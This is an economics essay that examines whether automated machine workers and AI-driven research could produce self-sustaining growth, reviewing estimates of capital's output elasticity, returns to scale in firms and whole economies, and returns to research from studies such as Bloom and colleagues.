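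In *Crazy Explanations for the Productivity Slowdown* (1987), Romer argued that the true elasticity of output with respect to capital might be close to one. Over long periods and across countries, output and capital grow at similar rates, as they would if the elasticity were near one. That would put d at the threshold for self-sustaining growth even with people still doing the work.

But Solow's model predicts the same pattern with no spillovers. When technology improves, output rises, people invest some of the extra income, and capital ends up growing as fast as output. A regression of output growth on capital growth then gives a coefficient near one even if the elasticity is a third. The correlation Romer pointed to therefore doesn't show whether investment caused the growth or resulted from it.

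N. Gregory Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil tried a different comparison in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth* (1992). (David Romer is a different economist from Paul.) In Solow's model, a country that invests a larger share of output is eventually richer by an amount that depends on capital's elasticity, α. With constant returns to scale, income per worker in the long run is proportional to

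(investment share / (n + g + δ))^(α/(1−α))

where n is population growth, g is the growth of technology and δ is the rate of wear. If α is a third, the exponent is one half, and a country that invests twice as much should be about 41% richer.

"A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth" compared income per working-age person in 1985 with average investment rates and population growth since 1960. Its largest sample had 98 countries and excluded those that depended on oil production. The estimated exponent on the investment rate was about 1.5, so a country with twice the investment rate of another and the same population growth would be about 2.8 times as rich. This implied that α, the exponent on capital in the production function, was 0.60, far above capital's share of income, as Paul Romer's theory would predict.

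Mankiw, Romer and Weil had another explanation. Countries that invest heavily in machines also tend to invest in education, so a regression without education credits machines with the effects of schooling. They added *human capital*, the skills that people acquire, as a separate input:

Y = K^α · H^β · (A·L)^(1−α−β)

"A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth" (1992) added human capital to the growth regression, measuring investment in it by the proportion of working-age people in secondary school. The estimated elasticity of output with respect to physical capital, α, fell to 0.31, and the elasticity for human capital, β, was 0.28. The regression explained 78% of the variation in income across countries, compared with 59% without schooling. Physical capital's elasticity matched its share of income, so large spillovers from machines were not needed to explain it.

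The fit is less impressive than it looks. Secondary schooling varies far more between poor and rich countries than primary schooling does. When Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare included all levels of education in *The Neoclassical Revival in Growth Economics* (1997), human capital explained considerably less. The regression also assumes that countries with better technology or institutions don't invest more for that reason. If they do, it overstates the effect of investment, so both elasticities are more likely to be too high than too low. The formula sets the exponents of the three inputs to sum to one, so, like growth accounting, it can't test returns to scale.

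The sum α + β still matters for growth because a higher sum makes diminishing returns set in more slowly. Mankiw, Romer and Weil thought α (machines) and β (skills) were each about a third, which makes the sum about two thirds. In their model, the gap between an economy's income and its long-run path closes at a rate of (1 − α − β) × (n + g + δ). If n + g + δ is 6% a year, half the gap closes in about 17 years if only machines accumulate, and in about 35 years if skills accumulate too. They found that the slower rate fitted the data better.

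### Jones's test of constant returns to capital

Charles Jones tested more directly the claim that capital's elasticity is one. If it were, higher investment would raise the growth rate for as long as investment stayed higher, as in the economy of machine workers.

*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995) checks this prediction against the history of rich countries. After the Second World War, many of them invested a growing share of output, especially in equipment, but their growth rates did not rise permanently to match, and in many cases fell. Jones also imagined an economist in 1929 who forecast American income per person in 1987 by fitting a straight line to its logarithm since 1880 and extending it. The forecast would have been wrong by only a few per cent, despite the changes in investment, schooling, trade and government in between.

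Something else could have slowed growth at the same time and hidden the effect of higher investment. Jones answered that it would have to roughly cancel that effect in one country after another, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Ellen McGrattan disputed the evidence in *A Defense of AK Growth Models* (1998), arguing that investment and growth move together over longer periods and across more countries. Yet they would also move together if fast-growing countries invested more because they had better opportunities. McGrattan's evidence makes Jones's test less decisive, but it doesn't show that capital alone has constant returns.

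The test is also much better at ruling out an elasticity of one than an elasticity of 0.5, so moderate spillovers from capital remain possible. With an elasticity of 0.5, as in the standard case, higher investment raises growth only temporarily, though the two cases differ in how long the boost lasts.

### Growth while people are still needed

No income-based estimate of d is close to one, the value needed for self-sustaining growth when people do both the research and the production. If machines do all the research, the break-even value is 0.68.

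| Basis for d | d | d + r, with r = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of costs in Barkai's 2014 figures | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Official growth accounts, 2025 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| All non-labour income in nonfarm business, 2026 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Machines and skills, as Mankiw, Romer and Weil estimate them | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Paul Romer's suggestion of large spillovers | about 1 | about 1.32 |

Growth eventually fades whichever measure of capital's share is used, although it might rise a great deal first. Even the highest share is well below the level needed for self-sustaining growth, and it includes land, taxes and profits that don't belong there.

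Mankiw, Romer and Weil's preferred two thirds for machines and skills would bring the sum to 0.99, almost exactly the threshold. This is less significant than it seems, because their model lets human capital accumulate without limit, like machines, whereas a person can spend only so many years in school. Once schooling stops rising, physical capital is the only input left to accumulate, and d goes back to about a third.

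### What changes when machines replace people

These elasticities are all local measurements, taken in economies where people do most of the work and at the present mix of machines and workers. Trammell and Korinek write that labour and capital today are gross complements, or at best on the borderline. If they are complements, adding machines without changing what machines can do would lower capital's share of income, so holding d constant at 0.39 would be an optimistic assumption about growth.

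Replacing labour with machines raises capital's exponent, because capital takes over labour's. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if land receives 5% of income, full automation would raise capital's share from 33% to 95%. No one could have predicted this from historical estimates of capital's elasticity, because people supplied most of the non-capital input in every year of the data. Partial automation would raise the exponent by less, and Jones and Tonetti's task-level accounts suggest that such shifts have been happening for decades.

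The 95% comes from subtracting land's share from a total that growth accounting sets at 100%. If doubling machines, machine workers and land raised output by more than 100%, the elasticity of the accumulable inputs could be above one even with land in short supply. If it raised output by less than 100%, the elasticity would be below 0.95. Income shares would look the same in either case.

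## Measured returns to scale in firms, industries and whole economies

Economists can't infer returns to scale from income shares, so they estimate them by comparing changes in output with changes in the quantities of inputs. Most of their estimates, which cover firms, industries and whole economies, are close to 1.

### How economists estimate them

Robert Hall developed the simplest method in a series of papers between 1986 and 1990. It is a regression of the form

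growth of output = γ × growth of inputs + growth of technology

Here γ is returns to scale, and input growth is the average growth of the inputs, weighted by their shares of costs. Suppose a firm spends 50% of its costs on materials, 35% on labour and 15% on capital. One year it uses 4% more materials and 2% more labour with the same machines, so its inputs grow by 2.7%. If technology hasn't changed, returns to scale are 1 if output also grows by 2.7%, and 1.11 if it grows by 3%.

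Cost shares work as weights because a firm that minimises its costs, and can't influence the prices it pays, gets the same extra output from the last dollar it spends on each input. The output elasticity of each input then equals γ times that input's share of costs. The weights sum to one, as in growth accounting, but γ can take any value. Basu and Fernald (2000), in *Why Is Productivity Procyclical?*, prefer this method to estimating a separate elasticity for each input, partly because inputs tend to rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

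The main difficulty is that firms know things about their own productivity that economists don't. Suppose a firm finds a way to get 2% more output from the same inputs and responds by expanding its inputs by 4%. With constant returns, output rises by about 6%. A regression of output on inputs attributes the whole increase to the inputs and puts returns to scale at 1.5.

One remedy is to use an *instrument*, something that changes how much firms produce without changing how productive they are. *Constant Returns and Small Markups in U.S. Manufacturing* (Basu and Fernald, 1993) uses oil prices, defence spending and the political party of the president as instruments. When the government orders more aircraft, for example, manufacturers hire people and buy metal whether or not their methods have improved. The regression then uses only the part of input growth that the instruments predict.

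A second problem, which instruments don't solve, is that people work harder and machines run longer in a boom. Statistics record the number of hours and machines but miss this extra intensity, so returns to scale look too high. In a later paper, Basu and Fernald add hours per worker to the regression, reasoning that a firm asking for longer hours is probably asking for more effort too.

Economists with records of many thousands of firms usually use a *control function* instead, which infers a firm's productivity from its behaviour. If two firms have the same staff and equipment but one buys more materials, it probably knows that it is more productive. The recent European and Canadian studies all use a version by Amit Gandhi, Salvador Navarro and David Rivers. Its first step assumes that a firm keeps buying materials until the last dollar's worth adds a dollar to revenue, so the elasticity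 of output with respect to materials follows from their share of revenue. The second step removes the contribution of materials and estimates the elasticities of capital and labour, using the fact that a firm that chose its machines last year couldn't have been responding to this year's surprises.

Because of the first step, these estimates aren't fully independent of the income-share method. In a typical firm, about half of the total comes from assuming that what the firm pays for materials equals what they add to output.

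### Hall's increasing returns

Hall wanted to explain why productivity rises in booms. If returns to scale are increasing, a rise in demand raises productivity without any new technology, because output grows proportionally more than inputs. Basu and Fernald repeated Hall's regression on his data for 21 American manufacturing industries from 1959 to 1984. Using instrumental variables, they estimated returns to scale of 1.17, with a standard error of 0.03. At that value, doubling all inputs would multiply output by 2.25.

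Hall had measured output as *value added*, which is a firm's sales minus the cost of materials and energy. Basu and Fernald then switched to *gross output*, which is everything the firm produces, and counted materials as an input. They also adjusted inputs for quality, much as the official growth accounts do.

| Data | Without instruments | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Hall's value added | 0.89 | 1.17 |
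| Value added, recalculated | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| Value added, recalculated, with quality-adjusted inputs | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Gross output | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Gross output, with quality-adjusted inputs | 1.07 | 1.02 |

They prefer the bottom right estimate, 1.02, which isn't significantly different from 1. The value-added estimates range from 0.66 to 1.17, wide enough to support almost any view of automated growth. The gross-output estimates differ by at most 0.08.

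Markups bias estimates of returns to scale that use value added. Suppose a firm's prices are 15% above the cost of producing one more unit, and materials take half its revenue. A 1% rise in materials then raises output by 0.575%, but calculating value added subtracts only 0.5%. The remaining 0.075% of output equals 0.15% of value added, which the regression attributes to capital and labour. A second bias works in the opposite direction when firms make pure profits, so the estimate can be too high or too low. When Basu and Fernald added information on materials to Hall's data, they estimated returns to scale of 1.03 with instruments and 0.99 without.

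This is a convincing reply to Hall, but it leaves a problem with capital. Labour and materials together take about 90% of revenue. Multiplying that by Basu and Fernald's markup of 1.15 gives 1.035, slightly more than their total returns of 1.02, which leaves an elasticity of about zero for capital. They admit that this is surely too low. In a later paper, they note that capital growth is almost uncorrelated with the business cycle, so regressions of this kind mostly measure how output responds to labour and materials rather than to capital, which would be the most important input in an automated economy.

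### Why estimates rise with aggregation

Basu and Fernald (1997), in *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production*, extended the analysis beyond manufacturing. They found approximately constant returns in a typical industry, but three results were puzzling. Estimates were higher for larger groups of industries than for single industries. Some industries appeared to have decreasing returns but showed little sign of the profits that decreasing returns should produce. Estimates based on value added still differed greatly from those based on gross output.

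The first puzzle matters most for growth because it may arise from firms benefiting from each other's expansion, as Ricardo Caballero and Richard Lyons had argued in 1992. Returns to scale would then be higher for the economy than for any firm in it, as with Paul Romer's spillovers from investment. An automated economy could exceed the threshold for self-sustaining growth by more than firm-level estimates suggest.

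Basu and Fernald's explanation is that the mix of industries changes over the business cycle. Makers of durable goods, such as cars and machinery, have higher returns to scale than other firms, and they expand more in a boom. Suppose durable goods make up half the economy and have returns of 1.1, while the other half has returns of 0.9. In a boom, inputs rise by 3% in durable goods and 1% in the rest of the economy. Total inputs rise by 2% and output by 2.1%, so the whole economy appears to have returns of 1.05, although the average of the two halves is 1.

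An economy can't grow for decades by moving resources into the same few industries, so this effect should not count towards self-sustaining growth. In the example, if both halves expanded at the same rate, returns would be 1. In *Production function regressions, returns to scale, and externalities* (1996), Craig Burnside also finds the evidence of Hall and of Caballero and Lyons unconvincing, and concludes that the typical American manufacturing industry has constant returns.

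The second puzzle leads to a useful check. For a firm that minimises its costs,

returns to scale = markup × (1 − pure profit as a share of revenue)

If returns to scale are 0.8 and profits are close to zero, the markup must be about 0.8, which means the firm sells its goods for about 20% less than the last unit costs to make. No sensible firm would do this year after year. Strongly decreasing returns are therefore believable only if profits are large.

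Estimates for the whole American economy are less reliable than those for industries. In *The aggregate production function in post-war U.S. economy*, Levy uses quarterly data from 1948 to 1983 and finds elasticities of 0.56 for capital and 0.54 for labour, which sum to 1.10. But the equation has no separate term for technology, so 35 years of technological progress may have inflated both figures. In *How Large Are Returns to Scale in the U.S.?*, Lubik (2016) instead fits a complete model of the business cycle, in which any increasing returns come from benefits firms confer on each other. He finds that returns are at best mildly increasing and statistically indistinguishable from constant.

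### Recent evidence from firms

The largest European study, *Returns to scale* (McAdam, Meinen and colleagues, 2024), uses the accounts of more than two million companies in Belgium, France, Italy, Portugal and Spain from 2008 to 2018 to estimate returns to scale for each of more than 370 industries. The estimates average 0.98 and range from 0.74 to 1.18. Returns are significantly below 1 in 32% of industries and significantly above 1 in 10%. Manufacturing, transport and information technology tend to have higher returns than hotels, restaurants and professional services.

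Company accounts record revenue, not the number of goods sold, which makes low estimates of returns to scale hard to interpret. Suppose a bakery increases all its inputs by 10% and bakes 10% more bread, but must cut its price by 2% to sell it all. Revenue rises by only 7.8%, so returns to scale appear to be 0.78 when they are really 1. When McAdam and colleagues allow for this kind of market power, the range narrows to between 0.98 and 1.08. Only 3% of industries then have significantly decreasing returns, and 15% have increasing returns. Most of the decreasing returns in the first set of estimates therefore seem to come from customers' limited demand rather than from production.

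Returns to scale also differ among firms in the same industry. *Scalable vs. Productive Technologies* (Chan, Hong and colleagues, 2024) finds average returns of 0.97 in 4.3 million annual records of Canadian companies from 2001 to 2019. Within an industry, the firm at the 90th percentile has returns about 0.07 higher than the firm at the 10th, and the largest 5% of firms have returns 0.08 higher than the smaller half. American manufacturing data show a similar relationship between size and returns.

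The higher returns to scale of large Canadian firms come entirely from a higher output elasticity for materials and other bought-in goods and services. Their elasticities for capital and labour tend to be lower than those of small firms, although this result is less robust. A large firm's ability to expand therefore depends heavily on suppliers, who would have to expand too if the whole economy were growing.

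*Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (Kariel and Savagar, 2026) estimates returns to scale in 62 British industries, using a survey of about 50,000 firms a year from 1997 to 2021. Returns are between 0.90 and 1.10 in 45 of the industries, and below 1 in only nine. The estimates run from 0.91 to 1.99, but the highest is for tobacco manufacturing, which has just 106 observations, and the next highest is 1.24. The sample does not include farming, which is the industry that depends most on land, or finance, education and health.

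Kariel and Savagar also find that returns have risen. Part of the rise could come from sales moving towards industries with higher returns, but estimates for successive five-year periods also show increases in many industries. British productivity nevertheless stagnated after 2007. They attribute this to markups, which rose at the same time, keeping weak firms in business and stopping efficient ones from expanding. In their model, productivity would have been about 20% higher by 2019 if markups had stayed at their 2000 level. If they are right, higher returns to scale within firms can coexist with slow growth for a long time.

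The British figures for capital are as strange as the American ones. Retailing has an estimated capital elasticity of −0.025, based on about 90,000 observations, which would mean that shops sell slightly less when they have more equipment. Four other industries, including textiles and electronics, also have negative estimates. A likely reason is that the survey doesn't record firms' capital, so Kariel and Savagar have to estimate it from past investment and a guess at each firm's starting stock. Errors in measuring capital usually push its estimated elasticity towards zero. The sum of the elasticities may still be roughly right if the estimates for labour and materials are too high by about as much as the estimate for capital is too low. But the figures provide little direct evidence about the effect of adding machines alone.

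### Where American estimates conflict

Ahmad, Fernald and Khan (2019), in *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production, Redux*, update the older industry studies. Using two datasets that cover about 30 years, they find constant or slightly decreasing returns. From the relationship between returns, markups and profits, they argue that the average American markup is about 12%, below the 15–40% that other recent studies report. A 40% markup with profits at 10% of revenue, for example, would require returns to scale of 1.26, and they find no evidence of returns that high.

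Other studies disagree about both the level and the trend. Kariel and Savagar's literature survey cites Wei Gao and Matthias Kehrig, who find slightly decreasing returns in American manufacturing, and Dimitrije Ruzic and Sui-Jade Ho, who find that returns in manufacturing fell between 1982 and 2007. Andrea Chiavari finds that returns have been rising, but uses data from Compustat, a database of publicly listed companies, which tend to be large. If large firms have higher returns, as Chan and colleagues find, that could explain why Chiavari's estimates are higher, but not by itself why they rise while others fall.

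These disagreements matter less for the growth question than for the study of market power. The American estimates cluster within about 0.1 of 1, whereas the break-even value of d is 0.68.

### Converting the estimates

That comparison is too favourable, because 0.68 refers to final output, while most of the firm estimates refer to gross output. An economy can't invest the steel it uses up in making cars. If returns are decreasing, the shortfall also accumulates along the supply chain, because doubling the steel industry's inputs yields less than twice the steel, which leaves the car industry with less than twice the materials.

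Let m be the share of materials in costs, and suppose that materials grow as fast as output. If capital and labour both grow by 1% and output grows by g%, then total inputs grow by (1 − m) + m × g percent. Output grows γ times as fast as this, so g = γ × ((1 − m) + m × g). Solving for g gives returns to scale in terms of value added:

γ(1 − m) / (1 − γm)

The formula appears in *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production* (Basu and Fernald, 1995), an earlier version of their 1997 article. The 2000 paper gives the same formula for markups, except that it uses materials' share of revenue instead of their share of costs. The two formulas are equivalent when pure profits are zero.

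Both versions are exact only if materials stay in proportion to output. Basu and Fernald point out that firms can substitute to some extent between materials and other inputs, so the formula is an approximation for a single industry in a single year. It is probably more accurate for an economy where everything is expanding at once, because there is less reason for the proportion to change.

If m is 0.5, value-added returns of 0.68 correspond to gross-output returns of 0.81. The gross-output figure is comparable with the firm estimates, and it is much closer to 1 than the value-added figure.

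The right value of m is uncertain. The average British firm in Kariel and Savagar's data spends 51% of its revenue on materials, but large firms spend a larger share. Dividing average spending on materials by average revenue gives 76%, partly because the sample includes many wholesalers and shops that buy goods to resell. With m at 0.76, the break-even value for gross output rises to 0.90.

| Gross-output returns | Source | Value-added returns if m = 0.5 | If m = 0.76 |
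|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Lowest euro-area industry, before allowing for market power | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 0.91 | Lowest British industry | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 0.97 | Average Canadian firm | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.98 | Average euro-area industry | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 1.02 | American manufacturing, Basu and Fernald's preferred estimate | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Only the top row falls below 0.68, and that shortfall disappears with McAdam and colleagues' correction for market power. All the averages remain well above the threshold, even with the higher materials share.

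Profits provide a check that doesn't depend on any regression. If firms don't sell below marginal cost, value-added returns of 0.68 would mean that pure profits are at least 32% of value added. Barkai's estimate for American corporations in 2014, which is probably too high, was 15.7%. Profits of that size would allow value-added returns as low as about 0.84, but not 0.68. The check covers only inputs that firms pay for, and it assumes that firms can't push down those inputs' prices.

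### The replication argument

Most economists would expect returns to scale of about 1 even without these estimates, because of the thought experiment about building an identical factory across the street. The argument has four premises:

1. The list of inputs includes everything that affects output, apart from technology.
2. It is possible to make an exact copy of each input.
3. The copies work as well as the originals, and the two sets don't get in each other's way.
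4. Both sets can use the same technology at once.

It follows that twice the inputs can produce at least twice the output. They might produce more, because the owner may find a better arrangement than two identical factories, such as one large furnace in place of two small ones. The argument therefore sets a minimum of 1 for returns to scale but no maximum.

The fourth premise is the most secure because, as Romer pointed out, any number of factories can use the same design. The second is doubtful for human workers. A firm that doubles its staff can't hire a second copy of its best engineer, and its founder can't give both factories full attention. Economists often explain decreasing returns within firms by the limits on what one manager can supervise. Machine workers would fit the premise better. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a developer could copy the best-performing AI system, whereas employers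 have to choose from people whose abilities vary widely. If limited management keeps some firms' returns below 1 today, full automation could raise them.

Firms of very different sizes also survive side by side in many industries. Basu and Fernald (1993) take this as a sign that returns are roughly constant, since strongly increasing returns would let the largest firm undercut the rest and strongly decreasing returns would favour the smallest. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Chan and colleagues show that large and small firms may use different technologies, each suited to its size.

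If the premises hold, returns to scale cannot be below 1. An estimate below 1 therefore means that either the estimate is wrong or one of the premises is false. The most likely explanation is that an input is missing from the list.

### What an expanding firm takes for granted

A bakery that opens a second shop rents land at the going price, receives its flour by public road and sells to people who already live nearby. The country's land, roads and population do not have to double, because the bakery is small. If every business in the country doubled, land would run short, the roads would fill up and there would be no new customers.

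Firm-level estimates can't reveal this problem, because they compare firms that share the same roads and the same population. Suppose that a 1% rise in total traffic slows deliveries enough to cut every firm's output by 0.1%. Each firm would still have constant returns on its own, but returns for the economy as a whole would be only about 0.9. Firms can also help each other by expanding, as Caballero and Lyons argued, so firm-level estimates could either overstate or understate returns for the whole economy.

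Estimates for the whole economy ought to show which effect is larger, and they tend to be higher than those for industries. But they mostly reflect the business cycle, and an economy can produce 3% more for a year without new roads or more land. Over longer periods, inputs and technology both grow fairly steadily, so their effects are very hard to separate.

The objection is weaker for infrastructure than for land. Governments can use output to build roads, power lines and ports, so infrastructure is an accumulable input and need not hold growth back if investment in it keeps pace. Output cannot be used to make more land in the same way, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the replication argument gives constant returns only when all physical inputs, including land and energy, increase together. The value of d for an automated economy must therefore be lower than these estimates, by an amount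 that depends on how much inputs like land matter to production.

### More consumers or more consumption

Past experience of growing populations may also be a poor guide to what happens when only machines multiply. When a population and its output both double, each person can go on consuming the same things as before. If machine workers double output while the number of people stays the same, each person's consumption has to double. People don't want twice as many breakfasts, so the economy has to produce better food, larger homes or things that people don't yet buy.

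Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, particularly if AI fails to speed up research. But they mainly reply that people already consume very different amounts, so giving everyone in a country the living standards of its richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude. This would need no new technology as long as resources weren't scarce.

This shows that demand could grow much more, but it may exaggerate how much production could grow. Some of what rich people buy is valuable because it is scarce, such as a house with the best view in the city, and machines cannot supply that to everybody. Statisticians also measure output by what people will pay. As a product becomes plentiful, its price falls, so further increases in its quantity add less to measured growth.

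The objection that people's wants are limited is strongest against forecasts of consumption. Self-sustaining growth requires machines to produce more machines, which can continue even if people don't want to consume more. A society that had everything it wanted could invest a larger share of its output, although it would have less reason to. Growth is therefore more likely to end because satisfied consumers choose not to invest than because their satisfaction lowers the returns to scale in making machines.

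### How much room is there above 0.68?

Erdil and Besiroglu present 0.68 as comfortably below the replication argument's value of 1, and describe their result as compatible with fairly conservative assumptions about decreasing returns. For a fully automated economy, the measurements support their main point. The average estimates correspond to value-added returns between 0.89 and 1.09, and returns below 0.68 would require profits far larger than anyone has measured.

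In the units that most of the studies use, though, the margin is smaller than the gap between 0.98 and 0.68. The 0.98 should be compared with 0.81, or with 0.90 if materials take 76% of costs. In the second case, an error of 0.1 in a gross-output estimate would change the answer. Most of the standard errors are smaller than that, but using different data has moved estimates by about 0.1.

The estimates also come from changes of a few per cent a year, or from differences between firms in economies where people do most of the work. Growth in an automated economy would double the stock of machines many times. The data do not rule out returns that stay near 1 for the first few doublings and then fall as shared inputs run short.

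The margin depends just as much on the other half of the condition, the returns to research (r). If r were 0.1 instead of 0.32, d would have to reach 0.9. The break-even value for gross output would then be 0.95 with m at 0.5 and 0.97 with m at 0.76. The second value equals the average returns to scale that Chan and colleagues find among Canadian firms.

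## How much research it takes to raise productivity

Economists usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of productivity by that of research over several decades. If research grows by 4% a year and productivity by 1%, r is 0.25. This works when growth is steady, because productivity then grows r times as fast as research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. Both growth rates are hard to measure, and an economy may not have been growing steadily.

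### The American estimate

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure research by what Americans spend on it. They take investment in intellectual property from the national accounts, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films, and divide it by the average income of men with at least four years of college. This gives the "effective number of researchers", meaning how many such people the money could have hired. If spending quadruples while graduates' pay doubles, the effective number of researchers doubles.

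Research spending is adjusted for pay rather than prices because pay rises with productivity, so the same number of researchers costs more every year. Adjusting only for prices would make ideas seem to be getting harder to find even if they weren't.

Bloom and colleagues measure average productivity growth in each decade, using data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics since 1950 and from the economist Robert Gordon for the 1930s and 1940s. The bureau treats research and other intellectual property as capital and attributes part of growth to them. Bloom and colleagues add that part back to productivity growth, so their r covers the full effect of research. Anyone adding r to d should therefore leave research out of K.

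Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year. Productivity grew by about 1.5% a year on average, though its growth slowed somewhat. Productivity growth per effective researcher, which Bloom and colleagues call *research productivity*, fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall comes from the increase in researchers, and slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

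Dividing 1.5 by 4.3 gives an r of 0.35. Bloom and colleagues do the calculation differently. If λ is 1, the research equation makes research productivity proportional to A^(−φ), so each 1% rise in productivity makes research φ% less productive. Dividing 5.1 by 1.5 gives a φ of 3.4, so r is 1/3.4, or 0.29. This is lower than 0.35 because they attribute the slowdown in productivity growth to ideas getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.32 comes from the published version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), and corresponds to a φ of about 3.1.

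Errors in the research figures could easily matter more than these differences. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, suspects that the official figures miss a lot of research. They usually leave out the effort of starting a new firm, and most of the research they count is in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of American workers. A constant undercount would not affect r, because if true research had always been three times the measured amount, it would have grown at the same rate. But if the official figures have become more complete over time, measured research has grown faster than true research, and the estimate of r is too low. Foreign research could make the estimate too high. American firms also use ideas from Germany, Japan and China, and if research there has grown faster than in the United States, the true input has grown faster than the American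 figures show.

Productivity can also rise without new ideas. Jones attributes about 0.3 of the 1.3 percentage points of annual productivity growth to better use of existing resources, mainly through declining discrimination, which let more women and Black Americans do the work they were best at. Jones stresses that the 0.3 is very uncertain. Excluding it would lower r from 0.32 to about 0.25.

### Which kind of productivity?

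The d + r condition requires a measure of technology that raises output by 1% when it rises by 1%. Total factor productivity, A, has this property, and economists call it *Hicks-neutral*. But many growth models use *labour-augmenting* technology instead, which makes each worker count for more:

Y = K^α · (B · L)^(1−α)

If labour's share is 0.65, a 1% rise in B raises output by only 0.65%, so B must grow faster than A to produce the same growth in output. When better technology raises output by 1.5% a year, A grows by 1.5% and B by 2.3%. For the same reason, an r of 0.32 for A is equivalent to an r of 0.49 for B.

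Bloom and colleagues' 0.32 is based on productivity figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measure A because the Bureau divides output by a combined index of labour and capital. The break-even value of d therefore stays at 0.68. If the figures measured B, the 0.32 would add only 0.32 × 0.65, or 0.21, to the sum, and the break-even value would rise to 0.79.

The mistake is easy to make because Jones uses a ratio of one third, which looks like the same estimate but is in labour-augmenting units. In neutral units it is about 0.22, with a break-even d of 0.78. Jones also assumes this ratio rather than measuring it. Jones knows roughly how much ideas have contributed to growth, but that one number can't determine both r and the growth of research.

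Trammell and Korinek make the opposite substitution. They use Bloom and colleagues' figure of one third in a model with labour-augmenting technology, where 0.49 would be correct. In that model, automating research alone sustains growth only if the ratio reaches 1. Since 0.49 is also below 1, their conclusion that the ratio is too low still holds, but by a smaller margin.

### If later researchers are less able

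The share of people who work in research has grown, and Ekerdt and Wu argue that the average ability of researchers has declined as a result. If the people who were best at research were already doing it, later recruits added less. In that case, effective research has grown more slowly than research spending, and a smaller increase in research produced the same rise in productivity. Trammell and Korinek report Ekerdt and Wu's corrected estimate of r as about 0.6. For r to be 0.6 instead of 0.32 with the same productivity growth, effective research would need to have grown by about 2.3% a year instead of 4.3%.

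Bloom and colleagues thought they had already allowed for this, because less talented researchers should earn less and so add less to research spending. But their reasoning holds only if pay closely follows research ability. A mediocre physicist may earn a good salary because banks also want people who can do mathematics.

The higher figure, 0.6, seems more suitable for machines, because their average ability wouldn't have to fall if they were all copies of the best system. It would lower the break-even d to 0.40, almost exactly the weight of 0.39 that the official growth accounts give to capital. Growth would then be close to sustaining itself if machines did all the research while people still did the production. But the official weight includes land and research, so the true sum is probably further below 1. Trammell and Korinek also use 0.6 in their labour-augmenting model. If the figure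 is in labour-augmenting units, it contributes only 0.39 to the sum, and the break-even d is 0.61.

### Chips, software and crops

Figures for the whole economy might not show what happens to individual products. In some growth models, a larger population makes more kinds of products, and the same number of researchers work on each. Total research then rises without any product improving faster, even though ideas are no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied particular technologies and firms.

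| Case | φ, if λ = 1 | r |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Transistors per computer chip | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| American listed companies | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |

Research productivity fell in nearly every case, which is strong evidence against the idea that a growing number of products explains the pattern. Cotton is an exception on one measure of research, by which its research productivity rose, but on another measure its φ is 2.5. The figures for companies are probably too high for the economy as a whole, because a company's sales or employment can grow at the expense of its rivals.

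The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a growth rate of 35% a year. To keep this up, the industry increased its research 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Chips have by far the highest r, even though their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's. It fell so steeply because the industry expanded research so quickly. Each 1% increase in research brought about 15 times as large a percentage improvement in chips as it did in the whole economy's productivity.

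The estimate of 5 for r depends on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues added up research spending by about 40 chip firms and equipment makers. Counting only the share of each firm's research that went to semiconductors, judging by its patents, raises r to about 7. Counting only Intel's research lowers r to 2.6, because Intel was tiny in 1971 and its research grew much faster than the industry's.

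Progress in materials science or optics may also have helped chipmakers. Bloom and colleagues point out that such spillovers can't explain falling research productivity, since outside help would raise it. But spillovers do make the figure of 5 less reliable, because if other fields supplied some of the ideas, chip research achieved less on its own than the calculation assumes.

Even if 5 is the correct figure for chips, it can't be used as r in d + r, because chips are only a small part of production. Trammell and Korinek note that Americans spend less than 2% of GDP on information-processing equipment. If a 1% improvement in that equipment raises output by about 0.02%, 1% more chip research raises output by 5 × 0.02%, or about 0.1%. That is a large contribution from one industry, but only part of the economy-wide r. The contribution would be much larger if machine workers ran on chips and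 did most of the work.

For software, Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson, which finds that the computing needed for many AI tasks has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than software efficiency, so the estimated r is above 1. At that value, better software could speed up its own improvement without additional hardware.

This estimate leaves out the computing power researchers use for experiments to test new software. Erdil and colleagues warn that growth in this computing power may account for some of the progress. Halving each year corresponds to a growth rate of 69% in the units used for chips. If the number of researchers grows by 50% a year and computing power for experiments by 100%, counting only researchers gives an r of 1.4, while giving the two inputs equal weight gives 0.9. The choice of inputs can therefore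 determine whether the estimate is above or below 1.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the usual interpretation of rising research and flat growth. They track the patents of all American firms over 45 years and look separately at how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They find that patents per unit of research have risen on average. Firms whose patents grow faster also have faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship has been fairly steady. The decline has been in the growth that patents don't account for.

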